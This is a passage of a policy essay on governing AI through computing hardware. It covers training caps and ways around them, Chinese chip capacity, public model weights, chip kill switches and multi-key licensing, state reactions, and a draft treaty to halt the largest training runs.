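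Hiding a training run is more realistic for smaller models. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, an older language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. In theory, a developer could have disguised that run as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Disguising Grok 4 the same way would take 50,000 jobs.

For now, distributed training is therefore a poor way to get around a limit on leading models. It is more of a problem for an authority that wants to stop everyone from training moderate-size models, because there may be no single operator or building to target with an order. The methods are also improving. Ansari cites research suggesting that large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, though it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the largest runs.

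### Getting more from each operation

Better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given result, so a fixed cap on computing gets weaker every year. Suppose an authority sets a cap at one-eighth of the computing it takes to train some dangerous model today. If that requirement halves every year, a developer that has always obeyed the cap can legally train the model after three years.

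The delay is the halving time multiplied by the number of halvings needed to bring today's requirement down to the cap. That number is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of today's requirement to the cap, so an eightfold gap takes three halvings.

The best-known estimate of the real rate is faster than one halving a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly five to 14 months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the computing needed every six months. The last column of the table shows how far an authority would have to lower its cap to keep the same model out of reach for four years.

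| Halving time | Delay from a cap at one-eighth | Reduction in the cap over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 15 months | 776-fold |
| 8 months | 2 years | 64-fold |
| 12 months | 3 years | 16-fold |
| 14 months | 3.5 years | 11-fold |

At the central estimate, the cap in the example delays developers by two years. The uncertainty is large, and capped developers may improve more slowly than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured progress came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. A developer restricted to small runs would get less from those methods. It would also have less computing power for the experiments that lead to new methods, and its competitors might keep their best discoveries secret.

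A developer can also get around a cap on training without inventing anything. Ansari describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model above a regulatory threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model below the threshold. This would get around a rule that covers only the models a company sells, but not a limit on chips, because the company still needs chips to train the teacher.

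Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits, lowering them whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing than before. This would help, but the limits would soon affect ordinary work. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose an authority turned that threshold into a ban and lowered it 64-fold over four years, as the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months. The limit would then be 1.6 × 10²³ operations, a third of what Covenant-72B used, and the authority would have to police university laboratories, small companies and groups of volunteers on several continents.

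Efficiency gains also weaken BIS's limit on rented chips. If efficiency doubles every eight months and the limit stays unchanged, in two years 758 H100s will be able to train a model that would take about 6,000 today.

### Keeping a lead without preventing a capability

Efficiency gains usually help the unrestricted developer too. Suppose a cap limits one developer to 1 unit of computing, while a rival has 8. If methods become eight times as efficient and both developers use them, the capped developer can do what takes 8 units today, which is as much as its rival could do at the start. But the rival can now do what would take 64 units today, so it is still ahead by a factor of eight.

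The gap will widen if the rival also buys more chips. Ansari notes that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, or 64-fold in three years. At that pace, the rival would have 512 units of hardware after three years, while the capped developer would still have 1.

Whether the cap has worked depends on its purpose. A government that wants its own companies to have the best models could be pleased with this result. If the worry is that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, the capped developer still reaches that capability a few years later, and the fact that another developer has an even better model does little to ease that worry. The delay could still be very useful if people used it to prepare, for instance by making dangerous DNA harder to order.

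### Chinese-made chips

China's own chips are the only substitute that gives it large new data centres without American permission. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a good measure of what they can do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images of the cooling equipment, that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Horinger is one of the largest data centres in China but has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

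Despite that very large gap, on the assumptions used above, Horinger could do as many operations in about six months as it took to train Grok 4. This estimate is probably optimistic, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and wastes more of the chips' capacity. Still, a developer with the whole site to itself could probably train a model as large as those at the frontier in 2025.

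The substitute is expensive and slow to build. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent and uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each, compared with 1.25 kilowatts per chip in a cluster of actual H100s, though China has plenty of electricity. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, the first building opened 20 months later, and the site took almost three years to reach its present size. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

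Huawei's total output matters more than any one site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with computing power equal to that of 880,000 H100s. That is more than the median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Huawei has relied on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling more memory would help, but even ten times the expected domestic supply in 2028 would bring Huawei to 11% of Nvidia's output.

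Such percentages are a good guide to who is ahead but can make China's capacity sound negligible. One per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output is 230,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly three more sites like Horinger. Limiting China to that share could satisfy an authority that wanted to keep it well behind, but would not stop it from training large models.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China's chips are spread among many competing companies, which would have to pool them to a greater degree than any American laboratory does. This is a good objection to comparing China's total stock of chips with one American cluster. It is a weaker reason to expect that the companies won't pool their chips, since the Chinese government could presumably order them to if it thought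 this important enough.

Some Chinese companies already seem to be training large models on domestic chips. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Cunningham examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in chips for running finished models. Its new Ascend 950DT does about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, but it reads from memory slightly faster, and memory speed mostly limits how fast a model can write answers. If the 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

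DeepSeek's plans fit this pattern. According to TechNode (2026), the company intends to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users, and has no current plans to train on them. The chips would match about 81,000 H100s in processing speed but about 190,000 in memory speed. DeepSeek may have to wait for them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make only about 320,000 this year, and other companies want them too.

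### Models whose weights are already public

The cheapest alternative is to use a model that somebody else has trained. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall or repair every copy, so new limits on training would come too late. Barnett and colleagues note that if dangerous models already exist, governments would have to focus on restricting inference.

Running one copy of a model takes very little hardware. If each parameter takes one byte, a trillion-parameter model needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and a single server with eight Ascend 950DTs has 1,152. A similar server with H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out on an office building's electricity bill. No authority could expect to find every such machine, and Barnett and colleagues accept that a halt might have to cover consumer computers if sufficiently advanced models had already spread.

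Chokepoints can't remove a public model, but they can still limit how widely people use it, because running many copies takes a lot of hardware. Suppose one eight-chip server can run 100 AI agents at a reasonable speed. A million agents would then need 10,000 servers with 80,000 chips, drawing about 100 megawatts. The weights would still be free, but the chips would cost $1.6 billion at $20,000 each, and the buildings would show up on satellite images. An authority that closed nine-tenths of this capacity would reduce the number of agents to 100,000.

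More chips can also make each copy perform better. A model often gives better answers if it has more time to reason, or if the user generates many answers and keeps the best. Someone with one server can do this for a few problems, but doing it for many at once takes far more servers.

Shutting down large data centres would protect against some kinds of harm better than others. It could disrupt an attack that needs thousands of agents working around the clock, but it would be almost useless against a user who needs one good answer, such as a working method for breaking into a particular computer system.

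Users can also adapt a public model instead of training their own. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for some purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original computing. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations, 1% is 10²³, which 758 rented H100s could do in about four days at the earlier rate. A company could therefore stay within the new American limit and still adapt a powerful model to its own needs.

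Harmful uses will probably need fewer chips as smaller models improve. Ansari cites work arguing that models well below today's regulatory thresholds can already pose serious risks, and that lowering the thresholds far enough to catch them would disrupt a lot of harmless research and business.

Barnett and colleagues list ways developers could limit the spread of models, including protecting weights from theft, offering dangerous models only through a controlled service, and training models that run only on particular hardware. The last idea would let an authority regain some control over a leaked model, but it has no working prototype. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is currently no reliable way to stop anyone with a server from running it.

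## Who holds the switch, and how others respond

An authority that could stop most of the world's AI chips could use that power against rivals and critics as well as against dangerous models. If someone stole the switch, or it failed, companies that had broken no rule would lose their computing power too. Other governments see these dangers, and some have reacted to off-switches that nobody has built.

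### Misuse by the holder

Whoever holds the key that signs chip licences effectively governs the chips, as *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out. The holder may not need to refuse a licence openly. Suppose a government issues 30-day licences to every cloud company in the country, and one of them hosts an opposition newspaper. Officials could delay that company's renewals and call it a security review. The company would probably understand that the reason was political, but it would struggle to prove it.

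A general rule is harder to abuse than a licence for each owner, because it also restricts the authority's friends. Location locks are somewhere in between. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which covers the political side of the FlexHEG design, describes chips that stop working unless they are close enough to an approved server. Whoever runs the servers can decide where chips work, but not which owners may use them. This protection is lost if messages to the servers identify the chips that sent them, because the operator can then refuse to answer particular chips. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest making the messages anonymous. Even a general rule can be aimed at one country, however, if it restricts a type of chip that only that country uses.

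Petrie and colleagues also propose a "baseline" of computing that no authority could take away, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose licence had expired could still work in a small cluster, or run models the authorities had already approved as safe. A hospital's software could then keep running during a political dispute. The approval would be permanent, though, so the authority could not withdraw it if someone later found a dangerous use for the model.

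### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Even an honest authority could lose control of its switch. In January 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15 million H100s. At the illustrative price used earlier, $2.50 per chip-hour, a fault that stopped them all would idle $900 million worth of computing a day, not counting losses to businesses that depend on it.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from August 2025, argues that nobody should build a kill switch into chips. Nvidia's chips help run CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and the company says a kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a spare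 key for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users did not trust it.

The Clipper Chip is a weaker precedent than Nvidia suggests. Its best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The flaw is better evidence that people will evade a built-in control than that criminals will take it over. The spare keys would also have exposed private messages, but a chip licence needs little more than an identity and an allowance, so someone who forged or blocked one would learn nothing about the customer's data.

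Licences could also be much narrower than the switch Nvidia describes. A law could limit them to data centre AI chips and leave out those in scanners and cars. Owners would know about the licence when they bought the chip, whereas much of Nvidia's argument is about secret controls.

Nvidia's point about a single target is harder to answer. A hospital may rent data centre chips to read its scans, so exempting the scanner would not fully protect the hospital. Longer licences and backup servers would reduce the danger of an outage, but longer licences would delay a deliberate shutdown. Dividing the signing key among several holders would make theft harder, but the holders would then have to agree to use it.

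### China's response to a feared switch

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. Nvidia denied having any way to control its chips remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World, referred to American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips and to unnamed American experts who said the technology for remote shutdown was mature. A bill that had not passed and remarks about what was possible were enough to give officials a reason, or a pretext, to act. The summons was a mild step, since Chinese law does not normally treat one as a penalty (Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*).

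The purchasing rules that followed had much more effect. From about August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and in practice blocked its sale. They then told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, according to Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the guidance could affect a large part of the market, though it was unclear whether it applied in every province.

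In January 2026 the US government approved sales of the much faster H200. Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips* reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million, but Chinese officials told them to buy only when necessary and told customs agents to keep the chips out. The Chinese government eased these limits slightly in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could apply to buy some, and that the total might be under 200,000, less than a tenth of the earlier orders.

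US export controls explain why Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but not directly why China turned away chips that the US government was willing to let it have. One possible reason is fear of a remote shutdown, which would lead officials to keep foreign chips out of sensitive places. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reports plans to bar the H200 from the military, government agencies and critical infrastructure on security grounds. But officials also considered making H200 buyers purchase a share of domestic chips, which would greatly benefit Huawei without improving security. An analyst quoted by Asia Financial thought Chinese officials were holding out for American concessions.

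The July decision suggests that fear of a shutdown was not the main motive, because China's leading AI developers would be obvious targets for one. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who saw the purchases as temporary relief from a shortage of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the goal. A real off-switch in exported chips would presumably make the security motive much stronger and help officials who want to protect Huawei for other reasons. If China did not buy those chips, the United States could not use the switch.

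### Europe's dependence on American cloud companies

European governments worry more about cloud services. In 2025 the research firm Synergy estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European market and that European providers had about 15%, down from 29% in 2017.

In May that year, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US government imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German alternative. In October the European Commission invited bids to supply up to €180 million of "sovereign" cloud services over six years. That is about €30 million a year in a market worth roughly €60 billion, so the contract will do more to define "sovereign" than to change who supplies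 Europe.

These efforts came before the June 2026 order that barred all foreigners from two Claude models, so they mostly responded to what the US government might do. The order gave Europeans an actual, though brief, cut-off to cite.

American companies have tried to keep their European customers by offering more local control. Microsoft has promised to go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud services, and Amazon has built a separate cloud in Germany with staff who live in the EU. A European provider offers more protection against an American order, but it usually still needs American chips. An American company could stop its own cloud service within minutes, while the US government could put pressure on a European provider only slowly, by blocking future chip deliveries. Licences built into the chips would remove much of that advantage if an American authority held the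 key.

### China's rare-earth controls

A country that depends on one chokepoint may control another. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the Chinese government began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and magnets containing them. Some carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May.

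The US government retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up its licences and the US lifted those restrictions. In July the US also let Nvidia resume H20 sales, a decision that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to the agreement on magnets.

The Chinese government announced much broader controls in October, covering five more metals and some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its Entity List. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but on 30 October he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls and the United States suspended the ownership rule, both for a year. The United States also halved a 20% tariff.

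China therefore seems to have won real but limited concessions with its rare-earth controls, and it did not get access to Nvidia's best chips. The clearest concession was the suspension of the ownership rule, although both governments were mostly withdrawing measures they had just announced. The H20 decision is harder to attribute to the controls because Nvidia had lobbied for it and some American officials wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology.

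Retaliation of this kind makes an off-switch less credible. The earlier model assumed a 50% chance that the authority would carry out its threat, so the target expected to lose 160 and gain 100 by defying it, and therefore complied. If fear of losing rare earths reduces that chance to 30%, the expected loss falls to 96 and the target defies the authority. China's leverage will probably weaken too, because other countries are now paying for alternatives. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company.

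### Dividing the key

In a three-of-five scheme, five parties each hold a signing key, and a chip accepts a licence signed by any three of them. Any three parties can therefore block a licence by refusing to sign. More generally, if there are n holders and a licence needs k signatures, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop the chip.

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a harmless company and a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one. If the holders make their mistakes independently, the threshold has a large effect:

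| Signatures needed | Refusals that block | Harmless company is shut down | Dangerous company keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 67% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.03% |

Three of five looks like a good compromise, but the errors add up over repeated renewals. With monthly decisions, a harmless company would have about a 10% chance of being shut down each year. The holders could reduce this risk by renewing licences automatically unless one of them objected.

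The threshold also determines how many keys an attacker must steal or destroy. Under three-of-five, a thief needs three keys to forge licences, and a saboteur must destroy three to stop every chip. Lowering the threshold to two makes forgery easier and sabotage harder. Extra signatures add little overhead. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) reports a test on software packages for robots in which requiring three signatures instead of one increased the signed file from 457 to 1,200 bytes and made checking about 2.5 times slower.

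The choice of holders probably matters more than the arithmetic. If three of the five are close allies who always vote together, they control every decision, and the error rates return to 10% and 20%. Adding more allies would make the scheme look more international without making it safer. A major power would therefore want enough votes to block decisions against its interests. But under a three-of-five rule, blocking a decision takes three votes, which would also let that power control every decision.

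*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring every key holder to approve a new rule, so that no group could impose one on the rest. Rules would expire after perhaps three months, but a majority could extend them. If extensions also required every holder's approval, a single holder could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign, which would be especially dangerous if it had secretly unlocked its own.

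Extensions create another opportunity to cheat. After everyone agrees to a stricter rule, a group with enough votes could secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Chips could prove which version they are running, but a government could claim that some had been lost in transit.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a way for states to restrict themselves without giving anyone a master key. Each state would lock its own chips into an agreed set of rules for a fixed period if the others did the same. Nobody, including the owner, could cancel the commitment early. Rivals might find this easier to accept, but it offers no quick way to respond to a danger the rules did not anticipate.

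### A treaty to halt the largest training runs

A worldwide halt would need shared control, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other decide alone when its chips may run. The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction.

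The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Covenant-72B, the distributed run described earlier, used about half that limit, and Grok 4 used roughly 500 times the limit. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and put it under monitoring at a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the limit above which runs would be banned. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100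 could be quite difficult to find.

Inspectors would also follow new chips and their memory from the factory to the data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the declared sites, they could use cameras, power measurements and checks on what the chips were computing to confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model. If they couldn't confirm this, the chips would have to be switched off.

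The treaty would at first rely on gathering chips in known places rather than on chip licences. Scher and colleagues see this as the only feasible option for now, because they expect secure controls inside chips to take another two to five years to develop. They suggest licences that need several countries' approval as an optional extra, mainly to discourage countries from leaving the treaty.

One weakness is the voting rule. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus, including on whether to inspect a suspected secret site, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty partly compensates by letting both countries use their own intelligence services, but a suspicion based on secret intelligence may not persuade anyone else. Other countries could join the treaty but would have no vote unless the council admitted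 them, so Europe would depend on two foreign governments instead of one.

### When a chip-producing country refuses or leaves

A treaty that China refused to join would not achieve a worldwide halt. Huawei is expected to produce chips equivalent to about 880,000 H100s in 2026. At the earlier rate of 400 trillion useful operations a second per H100, those chips together could reach the treaty's limit in about 47 minutes. Even if poor software and slow connections wasted nine-tenths of that capacity, they would need only about eight hours. An American refusal would matter even more, since American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

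Smaller countries with important factories would be easier to bring into the treaty, because members would stop selling them chips and equipment if they refused. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

If sanctions failed, the draft would permit members to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of a country trying to build superintelligence. Members would agree not to treat this as aggression, but non-signatories would have made no such promise. Bombing data centres in China or the United States would also risk nuclear war, so a threat to do so might not be credible.

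A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A country that is leaving because it wants to use them seems unlikely to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

Licences that require several signatures would give the remaining members more leverage. With 30-day licences and no spares, they could stop all the departing country's locked chips within a month. A country with its own factories could then start making chips without locks, though this would take time and the others might notice. Scher and colleagues also suggest "mutual killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. That could deter a departure, but in a crisis each side might fear that the other would strike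 first.

Whether a member would want to leave the treaty depends on how it weighs winning an AI race against the risk of disaster. Suppose keeping the treaty is worth 1 to a country, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth nothing. If the first country to break the treaty has a 75% chance of winning, breaking it is worth 1.125 × (1 − d), where d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. The country does better by staying if d is above about 11%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a similar model and finds a threshold of about 10%. But the threshold depends heavily on how much leaders value winning. If they think victory is worth 3, they will see staying as the better choice only if they believe the risk is above about 56%.

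The same work argues that inspections alone might be more stable than locks. If one country cheats under an inspection treaty, the others can resume their own programmes as soon as they find out. Under a treaty with locks, a country that had secretly learned to break them could race ahead while everyone else's chips remained locked.

### Building the capacity before agreeing when to use it

The main argument for building these controls early is that they take a long time to develop. Governments that wait for a disaster before developing secure chips could need years to respond, and tracking the chips already sold will get harder as their number grows. Barnett and colleagues argue that without serious work now, a halt will be difficult even if governments later want one. Delay would also make the eventual controls more intrusive, because an authority would have to monitor the users of any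 dangerous model as well as its developers. Without a prepared shutdown, leaders in an emergency might resort to power cuts or air strikes that harm far more people.

Supporters such as Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but they think the alternative is worse because a successful superintelligence project could leave a handful of people with unmatched power. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and a halt would prevent it, but much weaker if the system ends up controlling ordinary AI services while a secret project continues.

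The case against is that once the capacity exists, a government may use it for whatever seems urgent. The June order against Anthropic, for example, stretched a rule about military intelligence users to cover all foreigners. A government with sole control of the switch would also have little reason to accept limits later. Its rivals would have to assume it would use the switch against them, and China's reaction to a mere bill suggests that some would stop buying the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main limit on governing AI through chips is whether the leading countries will adopt the controls, and a switch with no agreed rules would make adoption less likely.

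Chip registers, inspections and rehearsed shutdowns at data centres would be useful in many emergencies, and they add little to the power a government already has over its own companies. It makes sense to start on them before agreeing exactly when to call a halt. A lock in every exported chip would give its holder a new power over other countries, so the rules for refusing and restoring licences should come first, along with an agreement on who holds the keys. Negotiating these terms need not add much delay, because engineers could spend the same two to five years developing locks that work.
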